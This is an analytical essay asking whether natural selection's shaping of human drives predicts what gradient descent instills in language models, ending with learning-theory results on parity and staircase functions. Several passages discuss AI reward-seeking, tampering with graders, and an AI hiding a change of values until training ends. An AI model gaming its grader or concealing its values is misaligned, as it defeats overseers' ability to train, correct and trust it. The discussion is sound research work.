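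The model assumes that the agent handles all its information by the same rule, however reliable the source. An agent with a suitable rule for every situation would need no likings. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption by arguing that likings are easier to evolve than knowledge. A mutation can easily make carrots taste slightly better, and each increase helps until the liking has corrected the agent's mistake. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a huge number of coordinated changes. They estimate that the basic rules of a grammar could fit in a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of nutrition would take thousands. The evolution experiments showed that it is important for each intermediate step to help. Likings meet this condition, but it is much less clear that inborn knowledge does.

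### What is left of the wish for offspring

These results are easy to over-read, because Samuelson and Swinkels's agent still values success at 1, and selection only adds a liking on top of that value. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar result in a different way. They distinguish facts that stay the same for thousands of generations, such as that sunlight helps the body make vitamin D, from local facts, such as where the prey is today. If an individual knew both kinds of fact, the best motive would be offspring alone. If it knows only the local facts, the best motive can be offspring plus an added value for particular actions, which makes up for what the individual doesn't know.

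An animal with motives of that form would want offspring, but it would also want food somewhat more than its own estimate of food's effect on offspring could justify, so it would give up some expected offspring for food. Rayo and Robson regard the fall in birth rates as incomes rose as striking evidence that people do the same. But a couple who stop at two children and spend the money on a larger house give up a great deal of fitness, and the model would explain this only if the added values had come to outweigh the wish for offspring.

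They also point out that there are other ways to split up the motive. The number of offspring depends on the individual's actions and circumstances, so a motive that values only certain actions in certain circumstances can produce the same choices without referring to offspring. Under the theory, selection could have built either an animal that wants offspring and also likes food, or an animal that has only drives. The theory explains why drives should exist, but not why the wish for descendants is as weak as it seems to be.

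### Too few children to learn from

Robson's explanation is that an animal that cared only about offspring would have very little evidence about which choices lead to descendants. It could try different foods and see how many offspring followed, but in a population of stable size, a couple has on average only two children who survive to have children themselves.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a numerical example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. For option B the probabilities are reversed. An individual that doesn't know these probabilities tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tied. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9. Half of the ties lead to A, so the individual chooses A two-thirds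 of the time and the worse option one-third of the time.

An individual with an inborn preference for A always chooses correctly and has 5/3 offspring on average, compared with 14/9 for the learner after its trials. The learner has about 7 per cent fewer offspring, so after ten generations its lineage is half as large as the other. The learner could nearly eliminate its mistakes by trying each option thirty times, but this would mean having about ninety children.

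An inborn preference avoids the problem because it reflects what happened to a very large number of ancestors. Animals can learn well when results come quickly and often. In an experiment Robson describes, great tits chose between two food sources without knowing how often each would provide food, and came within 5 per cent of the best possible result. A liking for food makes this learning possible because the bird gets a result with every visit, instead of once a year when it breeds.

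Economists explain why selection gave animals likings, rather than a fixed response to every situation, by comparing evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The manager knows more about the daily running of the business, so the owner does better to reward good results than to dictate each decision. Likewise, an animal can see where the berries are this year, which could not have been specified in an inherited instruction. Robson adds that an animal needs fewer likings than instructions. To choose between any two of 100 foods, it would need 4,950 separate instructions, one for each pair, but only 100 likings if it always took the food it liked more.

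Unlike great tits, people can talk, which gives them a way around the problem of small samples. A band of foragers could compare dozens of families and remember which ones did well. This would help them notice large, obvious effects, such as the danger of a poisonous plant. It would help much less with the effect of a diet on fertility, which takes years to appear and which illness, age and luck can easily hide.

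### Why patches last

Even if drives were the best solution only for early animals, selection might not have replaced them once brains became more capable. Ely (2011), in *Kludged*, gives a reason. He defines a kludge as a marginal adaptation that compensates for a basic flaw in a design without removing it. In his model, kludges accumulate, and behaviour can remain suboptimal forever, even though arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring.

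Samuelson and Swinkels's agent can illustrate how a liking that compensates for an error might make it harmful to remove the error. Suppose the agent underestimates the value of food by 0.1 and has evolved a liking for food that adds 0.1, so its choices are right on average. A mutation then improves its understanding and removes the error. All its estimates rise by 0.1, but the liking still adds another 0.1, so the agent starts to accept slightly harmful options and its fitness falls.

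The agent's understanding could improve gradually while its liking faded at the same rate. Its choices would then stay the same, so selection wouldn't favour the change. The redesigned agent would do better only when conditions changed and its understanding kept up with them. This is much like the citrate experiment, in which mutations that had spread for other reasons made the step to eating citrate harmful for thousands of generations.

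The illustration assumes that one change has to replace another. Lineages sometimes avoid this by keeping a spare copy. After a gene duplicated in birds, for example, one copy came to make a lens protein while the other kept making an enzyme. A wish for descendants could similarly have evolved alongside the drives without replacing any of them. Ely's model shows that poor designs can last, but not how much worse human motives are than the best possible ones.

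### Knowing where babies come from

An animal can't want descendants as such unless it can represent them, and it can't choose sex for that purpose unless it knows that sex leads to birth. The connection is hard to notice. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a successful birth. Any birth comes about nine months later, possibly after many other encounters. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth has argued that humans are probably the only animals that understand the connection.

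Nobody can directly date the discovery that males contribute to the young, because ideas don't fossilize. Herders who chose which males to breed from presumably knew this, and people have kept livestock for roughly 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, though the knowledge may be much older. The drives came far earlier, since mammals were mating and feeding their young more than 100 million years before there were any humans. Robson argues that likings came before high intelligence in general, partly because the brain's reward centres lie in evolutionarily old structures, while much deliberate decision-making takes place in the frontal lobes, which grew much larger in humans more recently.

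Even after people learned where babies come from, selection may have done little to make wanting descendants a dominant motive, because people who liked sex and loved their children were already having and raising them. A forager who also wanted descendants in the abstract would have gained only when the other drives led to the wrong choice and the forager knew the right one. Knowing that sex leads to birth falls far short of the full understanding in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. A forager could know that much without knowing which foods protect a pregnancy or how long to wait before the next child.

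### From separate drives to a shared scale

Drives can merge to some extent without becoming a wish for offspring. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has described how simple control systems might develop into something like beliefs. In the simplest, a detection system, one cue sets off one response. A cockroach, for instance, runs when it feels a gust of air, which often enough signals a predator. If cues become unreliable, because conditions vary or other animals produce misleading signals, an organism does better to combine several. It also benefits from being able to use the same information for more than one response. Sterelny argues that an animal with both abilities has something like a belief, an inner state that tracks the world without being tied to any one action.

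David Spurrett, also a philosopher, observes that Sterelny and others working on such questions have written mostly about beliefs. His *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* covers the other half of the problem, which is how an animal decides what to do with its information. Spurrett starts from the fact that a body has parts with several uses. An animal with only one mouth, for example, has to choose between drinking and eating. Such choices are complicated because each action takes different amounts of time and energy, carries a different risk, and brings a different kind of benefit, such as water, food, rest or a mate.

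Spurrett argues that preferences solve the problem of choosing between drives. A preference, in this sense, is a state that ranks the available actions according to the animal's present condition. Comparing very different benefits requires a common scale. Suppose a thirsty animal values a drink at 5, a meal at 3 and a rest at 1. It goes to the stream. When it has drunk enough, the value of a drink falls to 0.5, and it looks for food. If it had only separate drives and no way to compare them, it might stop halfway between the stream and the berries, or follow whichever cue it noticed last.

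Spurrett also argues that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs, and uses reinforcement learning as evidence. A model-free learner has no representation of how its world works. It tries actions, compares the reward it gets with the reward it expected, and adjusts its ranking of the actions by the difference. Such learners can solve some problems very well. Some dopamine-releasing nerve cells behave as if they signalled that difference, since they respond to an unexpected sign of a later reward but not to a reward the animal already expected. Spurrett admits that these learners often have an unfair advantage. A program that learns chess is usually given the exact position of every piece, while an animal has to work out what each object is from what it sees.

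Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain values different things on a common scale. In 2012 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that it does, citing brain-imaging studies in which activity in an area low in the front of the brain rose and fell with how much people valued things as different as food and money. In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not normally compute values on a common scale. They suggested that animals can learn directly which action to favour in which situation, and that brain activity that seems to represent value may have other explanations. Rayo and Robson mention a finding that complicates the idea of a single signal. Money and sex produce slightly different patterns of brain activity, which researchers had once been unable to tell apart.

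The dispute is hard to settle from behaviour. Robson and Robalino distinguish a utility that only describes an individual's choices from one that exists in the brain as nerve activity and causes them. If someone chooses consistently enough, an economist can always assign numbers to the options so that the person picks the highest one, whether or not the numbers correspond to anything in the brain. Saying that a person "maximizes utility" is therefore compatible with almost any motives.

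Even if Levy and Glimcher are right, a common scale for comparing options is not a common goal. A household uses money to compare rent, food and holidays, but that doesn't mean they all serve one purpose. Similarly, a thirsty animal can rank water above food without wanting either for the sake of something else. Selection may have set the values so that the ranking usually led to descendants, but the animal doesn't consider how many descendants it will have when it ranks its options.

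A wish for descendants could grow more easily if drives shared a common scale, because it could be one more value among the others and outweigh them more often as it grew. Rayo and Robson's model suggests that better individual information would favour this growth. The added values for particular actions should be large where inherited information is much more precise than the individual's own, and should shrink as the individual's information improves. But in their model selection makes this adjustment over generations, so an individual who learns that a liking has stopped being useful doesn't lose it as a result.

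## Is natural selection a fair model of gradient descent?

Theories of why humans have many drives rely on particular facts about human ancestors, who had too few children to learn from, knew little about what kept those children alive, and had their drives long before anyone could have wanted descendants for their own sake. Anyone who argues from human motives to AI motives has to show that training resembles natural selection in these respects, or that the differences don't matter.

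The best-known recent version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The relevant chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For" (*Resources for Chapter 4*, on the book's website). *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a critical review by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, paraphrases its claim: knowing how selection or training shaped a mind doesn't tell you much about what that mind will want in new conditions. For example, someone who knew only how selection works could hardly have foreseen that people would like ice cream and sucralose or use contraceptives. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, another critical review, published by Understanding AI, describes the link to AI: engineers never worked out how to build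 a mind piece by piece, so they grow one by gradient descent without understanding what forms inside.

Natural selection favoured spreading genes but produced people who want other things. Gradient descent also shapes a mind by favouring whatever scores well, so, by analogy, an AI will probably want something other than what its training favoured. This conclusion follows only if the causes of human drives are also present in training.

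Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI won't want what its developers want. Turner used the same human case in a 2022 essay to argue that an AI won't want reward. Both could be right, since an AI that pursued a bundle of odd proxies would disappoint its developers without seeking reward. But Yudkowsky and Soares also call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict". If that is true, the human case can't give much confidence that a mature AI won't want reward.

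### Genomes and weights

| Feature | Natural selection on humans | Gradient descent on a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What carries the information | A genome that builds a brain, which then learns for itself | The weights that produce the behaviour |
| Size and direction of each change | Random mutations, a few of them large | Small changes to all weights, in the direction that improves the score |
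| Frequency of feedback | A few births in a lifetime | Every predicted token in pretraining, every scored attempt in reinforcement learning |
| Cost of extra machinery | Energy and time | Few computing steps in sequence for each token |
| Whether selection continues | Yes, over generations | Until developers stop training |
| Whether the learner can represent what is selected for | No, while the drives evolved | Yes, before reinforcement learning begins |

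Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, rely most on the top row. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the question, but their point is a good one. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Most of what a brain contains must therefore come from experience, and none of that passes into the genome. Barnett and colleagues compare selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network. It would not be surprising if that network's quirks were hard to predict from the goal used to train the algorithm.

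Natural selection could build a wish for descendants only if a mutation altered the growth of the brain so that an adult had the wish after twenty years of experience that selection doesn't control. Gradient descent directly changes the connections that produce the behaviour.

This gives training much finer control over behaviour, but only indirect control over motives. With a sound grader, a good programmer and a reward-seeker can write identical code and get identical scores, however precisely the algorithm can adjust each weight. The algorithm also still changes weights rather than thoughts, and a goal exists in the activity of a running network. In a debate on the online forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that written reasoning adds another layer between weights and thoughts, and that learning after deployment would add more.

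### Aimed changes

Mutations are random with respect to what the organism needs, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight to improve the score. Suppose a network has a million weights and the score responds smoothly to small changes. A small random change to all the weights will point almost at right angles to the best direction. Half of such changes make the score worse, and the other half improve it, on average, by less than a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same size.

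Hamidi and Deacon (2025) describe the same contrast from an evolutionary perspective in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They write that selection applies a minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age, and has no error signal to show what would have worked better. They add that this one criterion was enough to produce animals that can fly, see and hear. They are discussing whether a single reward number can represent many objectives, but their example also suggests that selection on a single score doesn't have to produce a single motive.

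Reinforcement learning is partly like evolution, because the gradient specifies precisely how to make a sampled action more likely but contains no direct information about the rewards of actions that were never sampled.

In one respect, selection is better than gradient descent at spreading something rare. Suppose a gene doubles its bearers' number of offspring and one individual in a million carries it. If chance doesn't eliminate the gene early, its share roughly doubles every generation and reaches half the population in about 20 generations. In the policy-gradient example with the same starting share and an action that earned twice the reward, the action took a few million exact updates to become common. A rare gene grows in proportion to its share, while under the softmax formula a rare action grows roughly in proportion to the square of its share, which is extremely slow at one in a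 million. Some refinements of policy gradient rescale the updates to remove this slowdown, and shared weights can also help a rare action. But gradient descent is not always the more powerful process, even though its changes have a direction.

### Feedback, machinery and the end of training

Robson argued that people have drives because they have too few children to learn which choices lead to descendants. A language model can make thirty attempts at a programming problem in minutes and get a score for each. Reward in training is therefore more like food for a great tit than like offspring for a human, so one of the main reasons for inborn proxies mostly does not apply to training.

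But the feedback usually goes to the training algorithm, not to the model. The model may see the result of a test it ran, or find the checking program among its files. Otherwise, it has to infer what earns reward from how training has changed it and from information it already has. Long tasks also weaken the contrast, because a single score for a day of work provides little information.

Extra machinery uses an animal's energy and time. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* points out that neural networks have different constraints. Today's networks lean towards computations with few sequential steps, whereas evolution would accept a mutation that led to ten million such steps if they used little energy. A habit of writing tidy code probably needs fewer steps than working out what a grader checks and then choosing what will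 satisfy it. For a model that answers at once, this favours proxies like the tidy-code habit. It matters less for a model that reasons in writing, which can spread the work over thousands of tokens.

Selection on humans hasn't stopped, but it is too slow to have adjusted human drives to supermarkets and contraceptives. Similarly, once developers stop training a language model, its weights stay fixed while its circumstances change. But developers can foresee some of the new circumstances and train on them beforehand.

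The philosopher Will MacAskill raised this and related objections to the book. Evolution wasn't directed at producing anything that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas AI developers are trying to make models behave well there. They can observe a model in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and can partly examine its internal workings. They can also train against a general desire for power, which evolution often favoured.

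A defender of the book replied on LessWrong that its argument also covers problems that might appear only after an AI has reflected at length, changed itself or built other AIs, and that no earlier test would have found them. Another participant compared this to testing how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy, when the person would never believe the test was real. Reward-seeking is easier to test for than most motives, because researchers can make the grader and the task conflict, as OpenAI did with its invented documents about loops. Such a test still depends on the model behaving as it would if the conflict were real.

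Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because a breeder chooses what to favour. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would probably have those qualities across the present range of human behaviour, though the breeding might fail at abilities far beyond it. Others who like the comparison mention dogs, which have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, but dogs don't know what their breeders were selecting for.

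### Knowing what is being selected for

Turner argued in a 2022 essay that for reward to become a system's main goal, the system would probably have to start pursuing it early in reinforcement learning. Early on, it wouldn't know that reward existed, so it would come to value other things. People seem to fit this pattern, since they value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

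Turner has since withdrawn the argument. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur from the start and training can strengthen them. Turner attributed the mistake to not understanding how much pretraining changes the starting point, though the original essay had said its analysis didn't cover pretrained models.

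In the earlier calculation, if a pretrained model thinks about its grader in one attempt in a thousand instead of one in a million, the expected push towards that line of thought is a thousand times greater. In 100,000 attempts, the thought would occur about a hundred times, whereas at the lower rate it probably wouldn't occur at all.

Turner gave two other reasons why he now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining text often describes clever AIs as trying to get reward, and a model that comes to see itself as a clever AI might behave that way. It also seems fairly easy to give a language model particular priorities, so a developer could probably make one prioritize reward just by telling it to.

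Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and has said what would disprove this. When a trained system could either get more reward or complete the task, but not both, it would have to choose the reward in over 70 per cent of cases, across varied settings. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with the grader. This demanding standard excludes a model that merely finds a flaw in its tests. It would also exclude one that studied its grader closely and produced whatever scored well. The second model would be reward-seeking in the ordinary sense, and Turner agrees that current evidence doesn't show which motives lie behind such behaviour.

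An objection to treating knowledge as the decisive difference comes from the LessWrong debate. One participant had argued that evolution could never make humans want genetic fitness because the genome had no "knob" for it, meaning no simple genetic change that would strengthen that desire. AI systems, by contrast, already understand concepts such as kindness, so this participant thought training might find the corresponding knob and turn it up. Another participant replied that human ancestors did understand a good substitute for fitness, the number of their grandchildren, and evolution didn't turn that up either. On this view, someone motivated only by their number of grandchildren would have higher fitness than someone with the usual drives, certainly today and probably in the past. The second participant reported feeling a little happier picturing a couple of grandchildren than none, but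 worse picturing a hundred, partly because of a fondness for calm and reading.

One answer is that selection has had very little time to act on people's knowledge of inclusive fitness. Biologists have had a precise concept of it only since William Hamilton's work in 1964, two or three generations ago. Suppose one person in 10,000 had a gene for pursuing inclusive fitness and left 10 per cent more descendants because of it. After three generations, 1.3 people in 10,000 would have it. The absence of such people is therefore almost no evidence of how selection would eventually act on that knowledge.

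The answer doesn't work for grandchildren, which people have presumably been able to count for tens of thousands of years. With the same 10 per cent advantage, a gene for wanting as many grandchildren as possible would spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population in about 97 generations, or roughly 2,400 years. Even with a 1 per cent advantage, it would take only about 23,000 years. So either no gene with such a specific effect ever arose, or wanting as many grandchildren as possible gave little advantage in the conditions people lived in.

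Both explanations are plausible. The participant who had introduced the knob replied that selection needs more than a concept. People must sometimes want the thing, plan for it and carry out those plans successfully, and genes must be able to make all this more or less common. The claim that foragers who cared only about their number of grandchildren would have done better also seems too strong. In the model by Samuelson and Swinkels, caring only about descendants is best for an agent whose estimates are right on average, but foragers had poor information about diet and disease. A forager who wanted only descendants, with no liking for food or fear of snakes, would have had to work out from scratch how much food and avoiding snakes mattered. In a rich country with sperm banks and low child mortality, a person with only that wish would easily have more descendants than other people.

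So the human case is good evidence that a learner can understand what selection favours without pursuing it. It is weaker evidence about a learner that selection is changing quickly while it has that understanding. A person who decides to spread their genes as widely as possible gets no immediate reinforcement, and any effect on the population appears generations later. If a language model guesses what its grader wants and scores higher because of it, training can make that guess more likely at the next update. Whether it does depends on how often the guess leads to a higher score than simply doing the task.

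### When knowledge undermines a motive

Learning where a motive came from can also weaken it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses a family of philosophical arguments of this kind. Its introductory example is someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to cause it. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat values the same way. If selection shaped a value because it helped spread genes, and selection doesn't track moral truth, then the value seems to lose its justification.

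People who accept such an argument don't usually conclude that they should spread their genes. Dale and Saad mention the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines the case for self-interest but not the case for universal benevolence. Someone persuaded by them would presumably give more money to strangers and less attention to their own family's advantage, which is probably worse for their genes. Knowing what selection favoured can therefore lead a person to act less in line with it.

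Dale and Saad think something similar could happen to AI systems, which could learn that imperfect humans had shaped their values for human purposes. They compare this to a child with a strict religious upbringing who comes to doubt the teachers. An AI might also look for arguments that would give it values it prefers, or hide its change of mind until after training. In this way, a model that learned that training had made it like tidy code might stop caring about tidy code without starting to care about its score.

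These possibilities are speculative, and Dale and Saad describe the standing of debunking arguments as extremely controversial. The possibilities are also less likely to matter during training than after it, since a model that gave up a useful habit during training would tend to score worse, and the updates would restore the habit. The argument mainly shows that "this is what selected me" does not automatically imply "this is what I should want".

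### Three readings of the human case

People who accept the evidence on human drives still disagree about what it shows. Soares's basic point is that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value. He imagines an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that reasons more effectively about safe places and food. A fitness-maximizer would accept, but most people would refuse. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children somehow no longer had genomes.

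Soares separates this from a stronger claim, that an AI which valued human welfare only in the way humans value fitness would produce a bad future. A very powerful AI could satisfy its odd proxies much more completely, and the gap between them and human welfare would grow. The human evidence bears directly on the first claim. The second depends on how far proxies diverge from what they stand for as abilities increase. Small families in rich countries are one example of this divergence, but they don't show how large it would be in another system.

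By contrast, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats humans as a great evolutionary success. Its notes add that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that people in many premodern societies knew herbal methods of contraception. A population of eight billion shows that human drives have worked well for reproduction so far, but not that they form one motive, because separate drives for sex, food and child-rearing could produce the same growth. The early date for contraception also makes it harder to argue that modern families are small because selection had no time to respond to birth control, though the old methods were less reliable.

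Kaj Sotala objects to an earlier step, the claim that evolution optimized humans for fitness in the way a developer optimizes a network to classify pictures. Sotala's essay on fitness as a measure of selection strength gives the example of a breeder who wants pale moths. Among 100 moths, 36 have two copies of the pale version of a colour gene, 48 have one pale and one dark, and 16 have two dark. The breeder mates all 36 moths with two pale copies, 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of those with two dark copies. If each passes on 100 copies of the gene, the pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600. That gives the pale version a fitness of 45 and the dark one a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for pale colour, and the fitness values only measure how strongly the breeding favoured it.

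The same arithmetic applies when birds do the selecting, but in nature the favoured trait can change. Pollution in industrial England made dark moths harder to see, so selection favoured them, then favoured pale ones again when the air cleared. Some bacteria gain from making a toxin and its antidote, but once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin only wastes energy. When none of them make the toxin, the antidote wastes energy too, and once it disappears the toxin is useful again. Sotala argues that selection gave humans many desires, including those for sex and children, and that people still pursue that mixture. A desire for sex was never enough to raise a child, and foragers could limit their families through infanticide or neglect long before modern contraception. On this view, an AI trained consistently for one thing should stay closer to it than humans stayed to fitness.

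A critic of the essay pointed out that the comparison with infanticide is weak. Pregnancy is dangerous and uses a great deal of energy, so a woman loses much less by preventing a conception than by losing a newborn. The idea of a stable mixture also fits poorly with drives that don't specify particular actions. Curiosity, fear of death and concern for others are very old, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only when medicine made it possible. If an AI had equally open-ended drives, its behaviour could change a great deal while its motives stayed the same. Sotala accepts a modest version of the evolutionary argument, that behaviour may shift by an unknown amount in new conditions, but rejects the claim that the shift will by default be catastrophic.

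A reply to Sotala applied the same analysis to reinforcement learning. In the basic form of policy gradient, the update after one sampled action is

change in weights = learning rate × reward × ∇ log π(a).

The last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make action a more likely. The reward is a single number that sets how far to move in that direction, much as fitness measures the strength of selection. This description is correct for one update, and it explains why it matters which actions a model samples. Over many updates, though, the changes that high-scoring actions have in common accumulate. If the tasks vary and the high-scoring actions share only anticipation of the grader, these updates will strengthen that anticipation. The formula doesn't determine whether training will meet those conditions.

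### Learning within one life

Quintin Pope, who has written often on these analogies, and Turner both think researchers should look mainly at how individual people acquire their values. Evolution gave each person a learning process and a set of things the brain finds rewarding. Pope argues that once we know those and the person's experiences, knowing about evolution doesn't further help us predict what the person values. In his rough estimate of how to weigh the evidence when predicting the relation between training and goals, learning within a human life gets about 66 per cent of the weight, human evolution about 4 per cent, and everything else, including results from machine learning, about 30 per cent. Part of the reason is that there are billions of people with somewhat different brains and experiences to learn from, but the human species evolved only once.

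Barnett and colleagues make the same choice, because learning in the brain also directly changes the connections that produce behaviour. In their example, a child raised in a culture that considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree. They conclude that people largely get what they train for.

A good objection is that evolution spent a very long time adjusting the human reward system, and almost everyone inherits a similar one, whereas AI developers have to find a suitable reward. Their search involves many failed attempts, so it may resemble evolution more than childhood. Pope replied that people born blind still have recognizably human values, even though they lack the rewards that depend on sight and much of the brain area that normally processes vision is used for other things. This suggests that human values are not very sensitive to the details of rewards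 or brain organization. It is less reassuring about a system whose rewards differ from human ones in every respect.

Learning within a lifetime leads to nearly the same conclusion about reward-seeking as evolution does. In the debate over Pope's argument, another participant imagined a button that would give someone the greatest possible reward in the brain but also kill everyone else. Most people wouldn't press it, even though pressing it once would probably make them want to press it again. Their brains have reinforced affection, curiosity and many other motives, which give them reasons not to press it. So people don't generally end up pursuing the reward that trained them, and this would be some evidence that AI systems won't either.

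But the timing problem that made Turner drop the earlier argument also affects this comparison. Children form most of their attachments before they know that their brains contain a reward system, and our ancestors evolved their drives without any concept of fitness. A language model already has the concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts. A closer human parallel might be an adult who starts a job already knowing how the firm calculates bonuses. Some people in that position do the work well because they care about it, and others study the formula to get a bigger bonus. Even this parallel is loose, because the adult has motives reinforced over a lifetime, while a pretrained model has only learned to predict text written by people with such motives.

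How much these differences matter depends on what someone wants the analogy to prove. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ but doesn't think the differences are relevant to the lesson. That is fair if the lesson is that a mind can fail to want what a process selected it for, because one example is enough to show that this is possible. But the differences in the table do matter for judging whether a language model will probably become a reward-seeker, and several of them, especially the last, make the human case a poor guide.

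*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the analogy to estimating casualties in the Russo-Ukrainian war by noting that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties. Someone who knew nothing else might reasonably start there, but almost any direct evidence about the war should outweigh it. Broad analogies with evolution may have been useful in 2005, when there were no language models to examine. Researchers can now train networks, change the conditions one at a time, and observe which skills and motives develop.

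## Do neural networks build complex skills from simpler ones?

Suppose a language model has two habits, each of which appears in 10 per cent of its attempts at a task. One is checking what will count as success, perhaps by looking for the tests its program has to pass. The other is shaping its answer to fit its idea of success. If neither habit makes the other more or less likely, both appear in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of attempts.

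If each habit raises the score by itself, training can strengthen them separately. Once each appears in 90 per cent of attempts, the pair appears in 81 per cent. If neither habit helps without the other, training can reinforce only the pair. The policy-gradient push on the pair is proportional to how often it occurs, which is 1 per cent at the start. Training can still succeed, since the pair turns up about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. Six such habits would be much harder to learn, because they would all appear together only once in a million attempts.

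These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. A model that has found the tests will probably use them, so the pair may start above 1 per cent. If the model shapes its answer in half of the attempts where it has checked, the pair starts at 5 per cent. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because a model may learn the two habits separately and never combine them. Experiments on language models have found this several times.

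### Staircases and parities

Theorists have studied the same contrast in a simpler setting, where a network learns a function from examples that include the right answer. Each input is a list of d numbers, all randomly +1 or −1. The output depends on only three of them, x1, x2 and x3, and the network has to find out which three. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two such functions:

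x1x2x3

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

The bare product is a parity function, which is +1 if an even number of the three inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. The sum is a staircase function, because each term after the first multiplies the previous term by one new variable. Its averages show why it is easier to learn than the parity function.

| Inputs considered | Variable | Average output when it is +1 | Average output when it is −1 |
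| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | x1 | 1 | −1 |
| All | x2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | x3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only those with x1 = +1 | x2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only those with x1 = +1 | x3 | 1 | 1 |
| Only those with x1 = x2 = +1 | x3 | 3 | 1 |

At first only x1 affects the average output, so gradient descent strengthens the weights on x1. Once the network uses x1, x2 starts to matter, and then x3 does. For the bare product, no variable affects the average output until the network already uses two of the right ones, so no simple term helps it find the complex one.

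Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to d, the number of inputs, and that the same kind of training can't learn the bare product from so few. Methods that don't build their own features need about d³ examples for either function. With a thousand inputs, and ignoring constant factors, those methods would need a billion examples to learn the staircase, compared with a thousand for the network.

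Their general condition is that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. The function x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 fails because x3x4 adds two at once. The function x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 meets the condition because its last term combines only variables that earlier terms introduced. The condition is necessary and, apart from some unusual symmetric functions, sufficient. In this setting, the network has to be able to find the variables one at a time, so each must affect the output either alone or together with variables already found, but not every partial combination needs an effect of its own.

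Networks can also learn parity. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities with up to 30 inputs, of which two to four mattered. The task is hard because correctly guessing two of three relevant inputs predicts the output no better than guessing none, and with 50 inputs there are 19,600 possible sets of three. The networks still learned the function, but their error usually stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then fell suddenly.

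Several observations count against this being a lucky find after a long random search, though it looks like one. In a million training runs, no network succeeded very early, whereas some random searchers would have. Networks with the same starting weights took about equally long even when they saw different examples. Making the network wider eventually stopped helping, whereas adding more random searchers would have kept speeding up the search.

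Barak and colleagues attribute the result to a faint signal. A typical neuron responds to a sum of all its inputs, and whether that sum is positive has a slight statistical relationship with the parity, so from the first update the gradient pushes the weights on relevant inputs slightly differently from the rest. These weights grow steadily while the error stays flat, so measuring how far the weights have moved reveals progress that the error doesn't show. For a simple neuron, the number of examples needed to detect the signal grows roughly as n^(k−1), where n is the number of inputs and k the number that matter. With 50 inputs, this is about 2,500 examples for three relevant inputs and 125,000 for four, so each additional relevant input that the network has to find without an intermediate reward requires about 50 times as many examples.

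Gradient descent therefore had a signal to follow before the networks could perform the whole task, whereas Avida populations rewarded only for the EQU function gained no advantage until a program performed all of it. But the networks were shown the right answer with every example. Models in reinforcement learning usually aren't, so gradient descent's advantage over evolution is probably much smaller there.

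### Stopping at a good approximation

Parity also arises in Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. The best strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. If the heaps contain 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 tokens, the columns contain one, two, two and five ones. Taking the whole heap of nine leaves zero, two, two and four, so the player who does this can force a win. A player who misreads a single heap can misjudge the whole position.

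In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis trained a system on this game in the style of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The system struggled even from this small starting position, but it quickly mastered a variant in which each player owns some of the heaps, so that good play doesn't depend on parity. Nothing else about the set-up had changed, so parity was probably the cause of the difficulty. According to *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024), the difficulty grew with board size, and later experiments examined how errors in training labels can obstruct curriculum learning, in which a system practises on easier cases first.

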